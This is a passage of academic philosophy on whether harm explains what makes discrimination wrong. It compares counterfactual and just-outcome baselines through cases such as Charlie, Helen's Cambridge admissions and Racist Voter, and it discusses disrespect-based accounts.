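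The permissible-conduct reading has the newsagent's problem in a more general form. Suppose a burglar robs Sasha's flat a month after the refusal. The burglary lowers her wellbeing by 5, from 40 to 35, and would have lowered it by 5 even if she had got the job. Because the burglary is a later wrong, it doesn't happen in the alternative, and the refusal counts as a harm of 70 − 35 = 35. This holds the employer responsible for the 5 caused by the burglar as well as the 30 he caused himself. We can fix this as before, by removing from the alternative only the later wrongs that the act prevented.

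A harder problem is that several courses of action are often permissible. The employer could have hired Sasha, hired an equally good rival, or left the post empty because business was slow. Leaving the bullet aside, she reaches 70 if she is hired and stays at 40 otherwise. The condition that everyone acts permissibly doesn't determine which of these outcomes to use, so we need a further rule, such as choosing the permissible course closest to what the employer would otherwise have done. Applying that rule again requires the kind of guess about other possible worlds that the Straightforward Account relies on.

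The harm-based account also risks circularity here. If we measure harm against a world in which everyone acts permissibly, we must first know which acts are permissible, including which later acts of discrimination. But on the harm-based account, whether those acts are permissible depends on whether they harm anyone, and we need the baseline to determine that.

A defender can avoid the circularity by defining permissibility without mentioning the baseline, as Lippert-Rasmussen does in his own moral theory. On this theory, according to Knight's *Discrimination and Equality of Opportunity* (2017), an act is right if and only if it maximizes moral value, a total in which benefits to badly off and deserving people count for more. But this makes the baseline extremely demanding. If only value-maximizing acts are permissible, then in the baseline world everyone with money to spare gives much of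 it to people who need it more. Sasha's wellbeing in that world depends less on whether she gets the job than on how a society of moral maximizers would distribute resources. The permissible-conduct reading then comes close to the just-distribution reading, except that it leaves past injustice in place.

### Charlie and the injustices of the past

Charlie applies for an engineering job. Throughout her childhood, teachers and relatives told her that engineering was for men. She partly believes them, and she sends in a half-hearted application with gaps in the form and two lines about why she wants the job. The employer rejects it because she is a woman. He would have rejected it anyway, because it was the weakest he received.

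Charlie is not worse off on any baseline that begins at the time of the act. Without the employer's sexism she still wouldn't get the job, and no later discrimination stands in her way. Rejecting the weakest application is permissible, so she isn't worse off on the permissible-conduct reading either. But it seems wrong to treat the quality of her application as a neutral fact, like Sasha's earthquake, when it is a product of sexism.

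The obvious remedy is to start removing injustice earlier, but then it's unclear which life to use as the baseline and whose wishes to go by. Suppose we remove the sexism around Charlie from the age of five. She might have become an engineer with a wellbeing of 65. She might equally have taken up the cello, earned less, reached 75 and never heard of this employer. If wellbeing consists in getting what one wants, the actual Charlie loses little, since she didn't want the job very much. A Charlie who grew up without the sexism might have wanted it badly, or not at all.

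Philosophers who write about repairing historic wrongs face the same difficulty. In *Superseding Historic Injustice* (1992), Jeremy Waldron imagines land that settlers wrongfully took from a Maori group in New Zealand in 1865. To put the group's descendants where they would otherwise have been, we have to know what the owners would have done with the land. They might have kept it for their children, or sold it at a fair price to an honest buyer who then lost it at poker. Waldron doubts that a guess about such choices has any moral authority. A sale transfers land because somebody actually agreed to it, and a prediction that they would have agreed is not enough. Charlie's career would likewise have been the product of hundreds of free choices that she never made.

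Charlie's teachers learned their views from their own parents and teachers, but removing sexism from earlier generations creates a bigger problem, because Charlie would almost certainly not exist. Without sexism in her grandparents' generation, different people would meet and marry, or the same people would have children at different times. Christopher Morris argues in *Existential Limits to the Rectification of Past Wrongs* (1984) that people alive today often owe their existence to the wrongs their ancestors suffered, so those wrongs cannot have left them worse off than they would otherwise have been. In the formula for harm, *w*(baseline) is undefined when the person does not exist in the baseline.

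Going back only to a date after Charlie's conception guarantees that she exists, but it makes her loss depend on a date that has no moral importance. Sexism that held her mother back, and so left Charlie with less money and fewer books, would count if it happened after that date but not if it happened the year before.

The just-distribution reading avoids these problems because we don't have to work out how history would have gone. We take Charlie as she is and ask what she ought to have now. Waldron leans the same way, arguing that when circumstances change enough, a holding that began in injustice can become just, and that people who want to repair the past should mostly aim at a fair distribution in the present. But on Robert Nozick's theory in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), people justly own something only if it came to them through a series of just steps, so finding Charlie's just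 share would again mean working out what people would have chosen.

### What share would be just?

The just-distribution reading can't give a number until we choose a theory of justice, and that choice can reverse the result. The simplest theory is strict equality, on which it is unjust for some people to be worse off than others. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Indirect Discrimination Is Not Necessarily Unjust*, compares a society where half the people have 150 units of wellbeing and the other half 120 with one where everybody has 100. Suppose these are the only two arrangements possible, and that discrimination has pushed Ruth, from the group with 120, down to 110. On strict equality, her just share is 100, so she is 10 units above it. If the just arrangement is instead the one that is better for everyone, her just share is 120, so she is 10 units below it.

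Lippert-Rasmussen uses the numbers to raise Derek Parfit's levelling-down objection. Strict equality implies that the world where everyone has 100 is better in one respect, although it is worse for everyone. Some egalitarians accept this, and point out that they never claimed that world was better all things considered. Strict equality is also awkward as a baseline for harm, because it implies that discriminating against Ruth brings her nearer to what she ought to have.

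Lippert-Rasmussen's preferred theory is a version of prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it. He adds desert, following a formulation by the philosopher Richard Arneson. In Lippert-Rasmussen's account of it in *Private Discrimination*, the moral value of a gain is greater:

- the more wellbeing it brings;
- the lower the person's expected lifetime wellbeing before it;
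- the more the person deserves it.

On this view, equality has no value in itself. Extra wellbeing always adds some moral value, even when it goes to the rich, so the levelling-down objection does not apply. Lippert-Rasmussen (2020) answers the charge that this is a single-factor theory by saying that welfare, priority and desert are three features, none of which reduces to another.

That means somebody has to decide how much each one counts, and in 2006 he deliberately left the weights open. The baseline depends on that decision. Suppose two people share 120 units of wellbeing, and moral value is the sum of each person's desert multiplied by the square root of their wellbeing. If they are equally deserving, the best division is 60 each. If one is 1.2 times as deserving as the other, the best division gives that person about 71. Replacing the square root with a logarithm, which gives greater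 priority to the worse off, lowers the figure to about 65. Both functions are defensible versions of the theory. Yet if discrimination leaves the more deserving person with 68, they count as worse off under the square root and better off under the logarithm.

Desert-adjusted priority is also primarily a theory about which acts and institutions to choose. To turn it into a baseline, we have to give each person the share they would have in the distribution with the most moral value, and that share may be unattractive. Luara Ferracioli, in a review of *Born Free and Equal?*, imagines a world in which women may only work part-time and, as a result, children, the elderly and people with disabilities get better care. If the gains are large enough, the theory requires this arrangement. A woman whom an employer refuses full-time work because she is a woman would then have exactly her baseline share,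 and so no complaint. Ferracioli concludes that the theory needs a constraint against making anyone a second-class citizen. That seems right, but the constraint is close to a ban on discrimination, and if we build it into the baseline, we can hardly use the baseline to explain what is wrong with discrimination.

### Equality of opportunity

Another approach is to define "just" in terms of equality of opportunity. Segall (2012), in *What's so bad about discrimination?*, argues that discrimination is bad in itself because it damages equality of opportunity. Knight distinguishes three versions of this ideal, and Charlie's case shows how much they differ.

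*Formal* equality of opportunity requires a fair contest, in which employers judge applicants only on what bears on how well they would do the job. Charlie would lose a fair contest, so although the employer didn't give her one, her not having the job is consistent with justice. *Fair* equality of opportunity, which John Rawls defended, also requires that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it have the same prospects, whatever their social background. Knight reports an objection by Arneson to the willingness condition that fits Charlie's case exactly. If a society brings up its women to think it unladylike to seek good positions, they will be less willing to compete for them, and men can take all of those positions without violating fair equality of opportunity.

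Charlie falls short of a just outcome only on the *luck-egalitarian* version, which Arneson and Segall have defended. On this view, justice requires removing the effects of luck on how well people's lives can go. People don't choose their upbringing, so Charlie's shortfall counts as unjust. So would a shortfall due to poor natural talent, which Rawls's principle does not correct for. Only the luck-egalitarian version therefore supports the common intuition about Charlie, but it also applies to many disadvantages that have nothing to do with sexism.

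All three versions concern chances, whereas the formula for harm requires a level of wellbeing. In Knight's example, two applicants differ only in religion, and the employer chooses between them on that basis. Knight thinks the employer should have flipped a coin. Suppose each applicant's wellbeing would be 60 with the job and 40 without it. A fair coin gives each an expected wellbeing of 50, but it leaves one of them with 40, and that outcome is perfectly just. The applicant who lost because of his religion also has 40. He missed a fair chance, which would have raised his expected wellbeing by 10, but he has no less than a just procedure might have given him. To call him worse off on the just-distribution reading, we have to compare prospects rather than outcomes, as Ishida did to deal with Sasha.

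### Disadvantage within a just distribution

If the just share is the standard, losing out in one part of life may not be unjust. Lippert-Rasmussen defends this conclusion for indirect discrimination, which occurs when a rule that doesn't target a group puts its members at a disproportionate disadvantage. In his example, humanities faculties select students with a language test, and fewer immigrants get in. The immigrants go to law, medical and engineering schools instead and end up with better lives than everyone else. The test disadvantages them in humanities admissions but not in their lives overall. If justice concerns the overall distribution of benefits and burdens, as many people think, the test does the immigrants no injustice.

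Lippert-Rasmussen considers a reply based on Michael Walzer's view that each kind of good has its own principle of distribution, with medical care distributed by need and university places by merit, for example. A local disadvantage could then be unjust whatever happens elsewhere. Lippert-Rasmussen answers that a group may do badly with one disease while health care as a whole still follows need. He adds that distribution by merit may itself leave one group with fewer places.

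These answers work fairly well for the language test. They are weaker for an employer who rejects the best applicant because of her race, since by Walzer's standard the job should have gone to her, however lucky she is in other spheres. A local version of the just-outcome baseline could ask whether she has what she ought to have of this particular good. By that measure, she would be worse off than she should be even if she found a better job the next day. Lippert-Rasmussen confines his own argument to indirect discrimination, and he grants that a company that rejects African Americans because of their race treats them unfairly.

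Lippert-Rasmussen also warns against judging by group averages. Suppose the best-off 5 percent of men have 490 units of benefit and the other 95 percent have 90, so that the average is 110. A new rule gives every man 100. The average falls by 10, but 95 percent of men gain 10. He argues that justice is concerned with individuals, and the new rule looks, if anything, more just. We therefore can't infer an individual's just share from how their group compares with another. This is a reason not to assume that statistical parity, meaning equal rates of favourable decisions for each group, shows what a just outcome would be.

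### The two baselines side by side

Suppose we have settled on a theory of justice and can put a number on each person's just share. The table gives four people's wellbeing on a scale from 0 to 100 and the result on each baseline, using the just-distribution reading. The ordinary applicant lives in an otherwise fair society. The advantaged candidate has benefited from unfair conditions all his life. A prejudiced employer drove the emigrant out of a country where later persecution would have hurt him much more.

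| Person | Actual | Without the act | Just outcome | Counterfactual baseline | Just-outcome baseline |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| Ordinary applicant | 40 | 60 | 60 | Worse off by 20 | Worse off by 20 |
| Advantaged candidate | 80 | 90 | 70 | Worse off by 10 | Better off by 10 |
| Charlie | 40 | 40 | 60 | No difference | Worse off by 20 |
| Emigrant | 50 | 30 | 60 | Better off by 20 | Worse off by 10 |

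The baselines agree only about the ordinary applicant. A little algebra shows why:

*w*(just) − *w*(actual) = [*w*(just) − *w*(without the act)] + [*w*(without the act) − *w*(actual)].

The left-hand side is the person's shortfall on the just-outcome baseline. The last bracket is the harm on the counterfactual baseline. The middle bracket is the gap between what the person would have in a just outcome and what they would have had without the discrimination, so the discriminator did not cause it. This gap is zero for the ordinary applicant, so the two baselines give the same result. For Charlie it is 20, her entire shortfall.

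The just-outcome baseline can therefore register a loss that the act did not cause. Suppose Charlie has a sister with the same upbringing who also has 40 but never applied for a job in engineering. She too is 20 short of a just outcome, though no employer has discriminated against her. If a court made Charlie's employer compensate her for the full 20, the employer would be paying for what her teachers and relatives did. Most people want to say that the emigrant was harmed, which seems to favour the just-outcome baseline, but his shortfall of 10 is the 30 he would have been missing anyway minus the 20 he gained by leaving. It doesn't measure anything his employer did to him.

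For the advantaged candidate, the middle bracket is −20, because without the act he would have had 20 more than his just share. The act reduced this surplus by 10, so he is still 10 above his just share. He could lose another 10 to a second act of discrimination and still not be worse off than he should be.

One could combine the two baselines and count as harm only the amount by which an act increases someone's shortfall from justice. The ordinary applicant's shortfall rises from 0 to 20, so the harm is 20. The advantaged candidate has no shortfall with or without the act, and Charlie's stays at 20, so neither is harmed. The emigrant's falls from 30 to 10, so the act benefits him. The combined measure no longer counts the effects of Charlie's upbringing as harm done by her employer. But it also gives up the main advantage of the just-outcome baseline, which could show a loss where the counterfactual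 baseline showed none.

### Affirmative action as a test

Suppose the advantaged candidate loses a promotion because of a policy that favours women, and falls from 90 to 80. On the counterfactual baseline he is 10 worse off, but Lippert-Rasmussen can still defend the policy if it helps someone who is worse off and no less deserving. If the woman who gets the promotion rises from 50 to 60, and we again measure moral value by square roots, her gain is worth about 0.67 and his loss about 0.54, so the policy does more good than harm even though it harms him.

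On the just-outcome baseline he has suffered none, because 80 is more than the 70 he ought to have. An example of Knight's shows how natural this can be. Examiners are known to mark down a racial minority by a certain percentage, say 10 percent, and a university lowers its entry requirement for that minority by the same percentage. A minority applicant whose work deserved 90 gets 81. Without the adjustment she would lose the last place to a white applicant with 85, but with it she gets the place. The white applicant is worse off than he would have been without the policy, but only because the examiners' bias would have given him a place he should not have had, so it's hard to see that he has any complaint.

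Few real cases are this simple. Slavny and Parr's man who never personally gained from men's advantages might have 60 under the policy, 70 without it, and a just share of 70. He is 10 worse off on both baselines, which fits their view that the policy treats him somewhat unfairly even if it is justified overall. To apply the just-outcome baseline, an employer or a court would have to find out which men had benefited from unfair conditions and by how much, which is far more than anyone usually knows about a job applicant.

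The result also depends on the theory of justice. As Knight notes, no affirmative action satisfies formal equality of opportunity, since it doesn't judge applicants only on their likely performance. If justice requires a fair contest, the advantaged candidate should have won, his just share is 90 rather than 70, and he is 10 worse off. Rawls's fair equality of opportunity, by contrast, seems to require admitting some people with weaker qualifications because bad schools held them back, even when they will probably perform less well. So people who disagree about affirmative action will mostly disagree about the just-outcome baseline too, and it can't settle their disagreement.

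A more serious problem is that people with more than a just share can also lose out through prejudice. In another of Knight's examples, a planning officer in a Western town refuses permission for a Hindu temple. The town has plenty of room for it, and nobody would be worse off if it were built, but local Hindus have better opportunities than everyone else. Suppose the officer refuses out of prejudice. We can give each Hindu the same numbers as the advantaged candidate: 80 without the temple, 90 with it, and a just share of 70. On the just-outcome baseline, the refusal harms none of them, because each still has more than a just share. Ignoring losses to people who have too much made the baseline attractive for affirmative action, but it also means that discrimination against a successful minority can count as harmless.

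Knight directs the example at luck egalitarianism, and prioritarianism handles it better. The refusal takes 10 from each Hindu and gives nothing to anybody, so it lowers moral value however well off they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the priority-based view seemingly implies that nobody can wrongfully discriminate against an advantaged group. This seems too strong, since the view gives less weight to harms to well-off people but still counts them. The view can distinguish the planning officer's refusal from the promotion policy only if priority enters when we weigh gains against losses. We then have to measure losses from where people would otherwise have been, which is the counterfactual baseline. If priority instead fixes a just share from which we measure harm, the officer's refusal looks harmless again.

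Knight's solution is a hybrid view that adds a second principle to the harm-based account. Discrimination is wrongful if it fails to maximize desert-adjusted moral value, or if it violates formal equality of opportunity when the discriminator could have satisfied both principles. The officer violates the first principle. The employer who chose between identical applicants by religion satisfies the first but violates the second, because flipping a coin would have satisfied both. The first principle takes precedence, so affirmative action is permissible when moral value requires it. These results are sensible, but on this view the employer's choice is wrong because the contest was unfair, whether or not the losing applicant ended up worse off.

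## Wrongful discrimination that leaves nobody worse off

Unlike Sasha and Elliot, who did not get a job, the people discriminated against in Slavny and Parr's *Harmless Discrimination* lose nothing. In the main case, Helen is an admissions officer at Cambridge who dislikes being around dark-skinned students. She has read Lippert-Rasmussen's *Born Free and Equal?* and believes it would be wrong to harm dark-skinned applicants. So whenever she rejects one out of prejudice, she uses her connections to get that applicant a place at Oxford. Oxford creates an extra place each time, so nobody else loses one. The applicants like the two universities equally, and Oxford would not have admitted them without her help.

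The argument against the harm-based account runs as follows:

1. Helen's discrimination is wrong.
2. It leaves nobody worse off on any plausible baseline.
3. So discrimination can be wrong without making anyone worse off.
4. So harm cannot be what makes discrimination wrong in every case.

A defender could still say that harm is the only thing wrong with *harmful* discrimination, and that something else explains why the rare harmless cases are wrong. Slavny and Parr reject this too. Suppose Helen stops arranging places at Oxford, so the applicants she rejects miss out on a good education. Her conduct is now worse, but whatever was wrong with it before presumably remains. They also suspect that most people would condemn her without asking whether the applicants lost anything. But this argument assumes that Helen acted wrongly in the original case, and someone who denies that has no reason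 to think the harmful case involves a second wrong in addition to the harm.

### Why neither baseline finds a loss

Suppose a place at either university gives an applicant a wellbeing of 80. On the Straightforward Account, the harm is zero, because she has 80 at Oxford and would have had 80 at Cambridge without the discrimination. Removing later discrimination from the comparison doesn't change this, because Helen's act didn't prevent any. The permissible-conduct reading of the just-outcome baseline also gives zero, because no other later wrongs affect the comparison, unlike in the Jewish lecturer's case.

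There is no loss under Ishida's comparison of prospects either. Helen discriminates only when she knows she can get the applicant into Oxford, so the applicant's prospects are as good as before.

Slavny and Parr don't test the just-distribution reading, which at first seems more promising. Suppose the applicant went to bad schools and would have 90 in a just society. She is then 10 worse off at Oxford than she ought to be. But she would also have been 10 short at Cambridge, and a white applicant from the same school whom Helen admits is 10 short too. Helen neither caused nor changed this shortfall. If it made her rejection of the first applicant wrong, it would also make her admission of the second wrong.

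A local version of the just-outcome baseline does better. If the applicant was among the best who applied to Cambridge, she ought to have a place there, and she doesn't. She has lost one particular good, even though a place at Oxford makes up for it.

Some variants of the case remove this loss as well. In Cambridge University 2, Helen accepts the applicants but also gives them the option of going to Oxford. Cambridge University 3 is the same except that the applicants prefer Oxford, so they end up better off (at 85, say, instead of 80). In Racist Voter, the staff of a firm vote on whether to appoint an applicant. One of them votes against her because of her skin colour, knowing that his colleagues have already agreed to appoint her. She still gets the job and everything else a fair employer would have given her.

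If we define a just outcome as including freedom from other people's prejudice, the definition already rules out the wrong we are trying to explain. This applicant then falls short of a just outcome however well her life goes, so her level of wellbeing no longer affects the result.

### Discrimination without disadvantage

Removing every loss also creates a problem for the argument. On Lippert-Rasmussen's definition, treatment counts as discrimination against someone only if it disadvantages her or the discriminator believes that it does. In Cambridge University 2 and 3, dark-skinned applicants get an extra offer that white applicants don't. Thomsen (2023), in *No Disrespect*, points out that Helen then discriminates in favour of the dark-skinned applicants, though he considers this only a matter of terminology. It is also doubtful whether Racist Voter involves discrimination against the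 applicant, because the voter knows that his vote will not make the applicant worse off. In a further case, a teacher who dislikes the company of pupils from ethnic minorities gives undeserved detentions only to other pupils.

This gives a defender of the harm-based account a reply. Either the act puts someone at a disadvantage, and she suffers at least a local harm, or it doesn't, and nobody has discriminated against her. The reply saves the account as worded, but it doesn't seem to answer the moral question. Whatever we call Helen's conduct in Cambridge University 3, she acts for the same reason as in the original case, where she plainly does discriminate. If that reason is what bothers us in the original case, it should bother us here too.

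The original case therefore still matters, because in it Helen does turn the applicants away. Slavny and Parr concede that losing a Cambridge place may be a local harm for which Oxford compensates. But this loss seems too small to explain the wrong. Suppose Cambridge had too many good applicants and Helen drew lots to decide which to send to Oxford. Those who lost the draw would lose exactly what the rejected applicants lose, but hardly anyone would think she had done them a comparable injustice.

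### Harms that nobody notices

Another possibility is that the rejected applicant suffers an affront to her dignity, which harms her even if she never finds out. Some harms do seem to be like this. Slavny and Parr describe a philosopher, Diane, who spends ten years writing a brilliant book, then loses all interest in it after reading Nietzsche. One colleague destroys the manuscript before another can publish it, and Diane never learns of this. Arguably she has lost a great achievement, even though she doesn't know or care.

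If every affront to dignity counts as a harm, the rivals of the harm-based account all become versions of it. We can always define wellbeing so that it falls a little whenever somebody wrongs us, but then saying that an act was wrong because it harmed her would add nothing to saying that it was wrong. Diane had something valuable that the colleague destroyed, but it is much harder to say what the applicant in Racist Voter lost because of the vote.

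Ishida's appeal to a reasonable preference not to suffer discrimination is more precise. The Cambridge applicants may not care how they got into Oxford, but Ishida ties wellbeing to what a person would endorse in her optimum form, and in that form an applicant would presumably object to Helen's conduct. Suppose frustrating this preference lowers her wellbeing by 1 unit. In the original case she has 79 instead of 80, so Helen has harmed her slightly. In Cambridge University 3 she has 84 (85 at Oxford minus 1), which is still 4 more than she would have had without Helen's prejudice. Since Ishida's proposal compares overall wellbeing, it implies that Helen would do no wrong there. Counting the frustrated preference as a harm whatever else the applicant gains would avoid this result, but it would give up the overall comparison that Ishida wanted.

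### Harm to a group, and rules against harm

Lippert-Rasmussen's suggestion that we assess sets of acts as well as single ones offers a different defence. Arneson (2006), in *What Is Wrongful Discrimination?*, discusses people with a mild racial preference about where to live. Each choice may look permissible by itself, but together the choices can do great social harm. Similarly, Helen might contribute to a racist culture that harms many people, even though she harms none of her own applicants.

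Slavny and Parr respond by supposing that Helen hides her discrimination very well. Her colleagues think of her as a champion of racial equality and attribute the lack of dark-skinned students at Cambridge to other causes. Her conduct doesn't encourage anyone else to discriminate. Thomsen doubts that this removes all the harm. A white Cambridge and a dark-skinned Oxford could deepen racial divisions even if both provide an excellent education, and applicants might guess why they received such an unusual offer and feel humiliated. We could suppose instead that Helen's interference brings the two universities closer to a proportional mix. But she could hide her motive only by deceiving people, and we may be reacting to the deception.

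Most of these complications don't arise in Racist Voter, particularly if the ballot is secret. One lost vote doesn't create segregation, and nobody has to know whose vote it was.

A defender can grant that the act was harmless and still support a rule against it. Thomsen mentions this option, citing Arneson. On this view, discrimination usually does harm, so we have reason to uphold a norm against it even if a particular act does none. An exception for harmless discrimination would also be dangerous, since many prejudiced people would wrongly believe it applied to them.

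This is a good reason for Cambridge to dismiss Helen, but it may not explain what she did to the applicants. Someone who drives through a red light on an empty road at night breaks a rule that prevents a lot of harm, and the police may reasonably fine him, but he hasn't wronged any particular person. If all Helen did wrong was break a rule, the applicants have no more complaint against her than anybody else does. Some defenders of the harm-based account may accept that conclusion.

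### A bad character or a wrongful act

They could go further and reject the first premise. On this view, Helen and the racist voter have objectionable attitudes, and we rightly think less of them, but what they *do* is permissible.

Slavny and Parr think this reply has unacceptable implications if it rests on the general claim that intentions never affect whether an act is permissible. Suppose criminals will kill a woman's family unless she robs a post office. The threat would justify the robbery, but she ignores it and robs the post office for the thrill. Or suppose a poisoner has given a man a dose that will kill him slowly and painfully, and a second poisoner, who only wants to kill him, adds another dose that happens to spare him the pain. If intentions never matter, the woman and the second poisoner both act permissibly. The philosopher Thomas Scanlon, who generally denies that intentions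 determine permissibility, allows that refusing someone a benefit out of contempt for her race may be an exception.

Thomsen replies that our reaction to Helen has too many possible causes to support any conclusion about prejudice. We may be reacting to her breaking the rules of her profession, to her ignoring the idea that places should go to the best applicants, or to her plainly bad character. To separate these influences, he constructs Cambridge University 4, in which Helen has no racial prejudice and gives everyone's interests the same weight. She makes the Oxford offers to dark-skinned applicants because of a drunken bet that she could subvert admissions along racial lines without anyone noticing. Thomsen finds this about as bad as Cambridge University 3 and concludes that the prejudice made no discernible difference.

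This clever test helps the harm-based account less than it might seem. The applicants in Cambridge University 4 are no worse off either, so if Helen acts wrongly, harm to them can't be the reason. Thomsen can answer that Helen wrongs the university by abusing her position, and that this isn't a wrong of discrimination. Hellman takes a similar view of a school that rejects children whose names begin with A.

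Slavny and Parr object that Helen also wrongs the applicants. To show that professional duties aren't essential, they imagine a millionaire who draws names at random from the phone book, throws away those he dislikes on racist grounds, and gives money to the rest. They say he harms nobody. Thomsen disagrees, because the people whose names the millionaire throws away would have received money if not for his racism. On the Straightforward Account, Thomsen seems to be right, so this case can't show that harmless discrimination is wrong outside a professional role.

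The debate has since turned to when a bad intention makes an act wrong. Arneson imagines angrily sticking pins in a Justin Bieber doll while knowing that this can't hurt the singer. Arneson thinks this may be stupid but isn't wrong, because an act must cause harm to be wrong. In *Revisiting Harmless Discrimination*, Parr agrees that it isn't wrong but rejects this explanation. He proposes that a discriminatory act can be wrong because of its intention only if it has some probability of *affecting* the target, for better or worse.

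The proposal fits Parr's own example. A law firm offers Marta a job, but because its hiring committee doesn't want Hispanic colleagues, it secretly arranges a better one for her at the firm she likes most. The committee affects her but doesn't harm her. Parr extends the idea to a committee that will discriminate against Marta only if the sun shines that day. It rains, so the committee treats her fairly, but in Parr's view it still wrongs her. He thinks it is enough that the discriminator believes there is some chance of an effect, or that the evidence suggests one, even if the facts rule it out.

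Racist Voter fits Parr's answer to Arneson less well. The voter knows that the firm has already decided to appoint the applicant, the evidence supports this belief, and his vote changes nothing. By all of these tests, his chance of affecting her seems to be zero, so his vote is more like the pins in the doll than the plot against Marta. Unless merely voting on someone's future counts as affecting her, Parr's answer means he must give up this case, one of the original counterexamples. He can keep Helen's cases, since she changes which offers the applicants receive.

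### Adding inferior treatment to the account

If harm isn't necessary for discrimination to be wrong, it could still be part of the explanation. Katharina Berndt Rasmussen has discussed a hybrid account on which discrimination is wrong if it makes the discriminatee worse off *or* treats her as inferior.

Three cases show when each part of the account applies. Suppose an insurer charges Alex 300 a year more than a woman of the same age because men have more accidents. He is worse off, but the insurer gives his interests their full weight and so doesn't treat him as inferior. If Kim loses a job because the employer despises her race, both parts apply. Now suppose a soup kitchen serves everyone the same meal at the same time but seats Black guests at a separate table, because the staff think them unfit to eat with white people. Only the second part explains what is wrong here, because if the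 guests don't mind where they sit, they may be no worse off than they would be at a shared table, and they are much better off than if the kitchen closed.

The second part doesn't depend on what would have happened otherwise, so it also covers Sasha and Elliot if the refusal and the prejudiced vote treated them as inferior.

But the hybrid account remains an account of harm only if being treated as inferior lowers a person's wellbeing, and then it faces the objection to counting every affront to dignity as a harm. Otherwise it is a pluralist view on which harm is one of two things that can make discrimination wrong. Slavny and Parr similarly think that whether discrimination is wrong, and how seriously, depends partly on harm and partly on the reasons the discriminator acts on. Measuring harm still requires a baseline, but discrimination can be wrong without leaving anyone below it.

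### When discrimination kills

Bengtson's problem comes from a case at the opposite extreme, where the victim appears to lose everything. In *Is Discrimination Harmful?*, a man called Gunner wants to kill somebody and sees a Black person and a white person. He shoots the Black person because he believes Black people are morally inferior. The victim dies at once without suffering, no one else is harmed, and nobody ever finds out.

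Killing someone chosen by a coin toss would also be wrong. Bengtson thinks choosing the victim by race makes the killing worse, or wrong in an additional way, and that a theory of discrimination has to explain this. Defenders of the harm-based account must therefore explain how the discrimination left the victim worse off. But a dead person no longer exists, so it isn't obvious that he can be worse off than before. Philosophers have long faced the same puzzle about why death is bad for the person who dies.

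The most popular solution is that death is bad because of the good life it takes away. The baseline is the longer life the victim would have had, and we compare his whole actual life with it. If his life contained 40 units of wellbeing and would have contained 70, he is 30 worse off. This avoids having to give a dead person a level of wellbeing, and it works for most victims. Bengtson objects that it fails if a truck would have killed the victim a moment later, or if the rest of his life would have been miserable, since the killing would still be wrong. Both cases are versions of the problem that Sasha's bullet raised.

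Bengtson also considers views on which the badness of a death depends on the life before it. On one view, a death is bad when it is a decline from a life that contained good things. Adapted to discrimination, the comparison is with a life free of discrimination, so the view implies no harm to someone who had already suffered a great deal of it. On another view, death is worse for people who have had less. Adapted the same way, this view implies no harm to someone who had never suffered discrimination before. These adaptations are rather artificial, since a defender could keep the ordinary goods of life in the comparison, but Bengtson answers that killing a person whose life contained no such goods would still be wrong.

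Appealing to the victim's preference not to suffer discrimination also has problems. He might have wanted to die this way, unknown to Gunner. And if the frustrated preference harms him after he is dead, the account depends on the disputed idea that the dead can be harmed.

A more basic problem arises even when the victim would have had a long and happy life. His loss of 30 units is the harm of being *killed*. To find the harm of being chosen by race, we must compare the shooting with one in which Gunner tosses a coin. The discrimination left the victim no worse off if the coin would also have picked him, and 30 units worse off if it would have picked the other man. Averaging the two results gives 15, but it is odd to think that the racism in Gunner's choice gets worse or better depending on how he would have chosen otherwise. The just-outcome baseline doesn't isolate the racism either. Nobody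 murders the victim in a just outcome, so he falls 30 units short of it, but he would have fallen just as far short if the coin had picked him.

### Disrespect instead of loss

Disrespect accounts don't have this problem because they locate the wrong in how Gunner regards or treats his victim. In a passage that Thomsen quotes, Larry Alexander gives a version on which incorrectly judging someone to have lesser moral worth, and treating her accordingly, is wrong "regardless of the gravity of its effects", though he later abandoned this view. On Benjamin Eidelson's broader version, discrimination is intrinsically wrong when it manifests a failure to show people the respect they are due, which includes valuing their interests equally unless there is good reason not to. Someone can fail in this way through simple disregard, without believing that the other person is inferior.

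For Hellman, an act demeans a person if it expresses that she is not of equal moral worth and the person who does it has a superior social position. Bengtson reports that, on Hellman's view, secret discrimination can also demean, because it is enough that the act *would* have this meaning if people knew about it. Gunner's secret killing and Helen's offers can therefore both be demeaning.

The condition about social position is harder to apply to another of Bengtson's examples, in which a lone racist kills someone in an otherwise egalitarian society. Bengtson thinks the killing would still be wrong as discrimination. If the killer has no higher social standing than the victim, Hellman would need to count the power that comes from holding a gun in order to agree.

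None of these accounts needs a baseline of welfare, but one like Eidelson's does need a standard for judging when someone's interests get too little weight. Thomsen works out what this standard should be. Suppose two employers favour group B over group D. The first gives D's interests half the weight they deserve and B's exactly what they deserve. The second gives D's interests the weight they deserve and B's twice what they deserve. If disrespect meant giving people's interests less weight than they deserve, only the first employer would disrespect D, although both give D's interests half the weight they give B's.

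Comparing D only with B would catch both employers, but it would also condemn firefighters who save babies before parrots, since they give parrots less weight. Thomsen therefore compares ratios:

weight given to D ÷ weight D deserves < weight given to B ÷ weight B deserves.

The discriminator disrespects D when this condition holds. The ratios are ½ and 1 for the first employer and 1 and 2 for the second, so both employers are disrespectful. The firefighters give babies and parrots exactly the weight each deserves, so their ratios are equal. The formula does not refer to how well anyone's life goes.

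The main difficulty is whether disrespect makes an act wrong or only reflects badly on the person who does it. Thomsen illustrates this with a student called Adam, who is deciding whom to invite to a study group. Because Fatima is Arabic, Adam gives less weight to the benefit she would get from joining, so he invites Christopher but not her. In another version, he discounts her interests just as much, but he also enjoys the company of Arabic people. If joining is worth 10 to her, for example, he might count it as 6 and add 4 for his own enjoyment. The two effects cancel out, so he invites them both. If disrespect itself counts against an act, inviting Fatima is just as bad in that respect as leaving her out was. Thomsen thinks inviting her isn't bad in any respect, and that Adam does the right thing for the wrong reasons.

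A defender of the disrespect account could reply that disrespect matters only when it leads to worse treatment. Adam then does not wrong Fatima, but the reply also excuses Helen in Cambridge University 3, whose prejudice leads to a better offer, and the racist voter, whose prejudice has no effect. The defender could instead insist that Adam wrongs Fatima by inviting her. Both answers are awkward, which seems to me a reason to rely more on the original Cambridge case, in which the applicants do lose the place they applied for, than on the variants meant to strengthen it.

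### What people think makes discrimination wrong

Much of this argument relies on philosophers' intuitions about cases, which raises the question of whether other people share them. Psychologists studied related judgements well before philosophers did. In 2003 Janet Swim and colleagues published experiments testing how a person's intent and the harm to the target each affected judgements of prejudice and discrimination.

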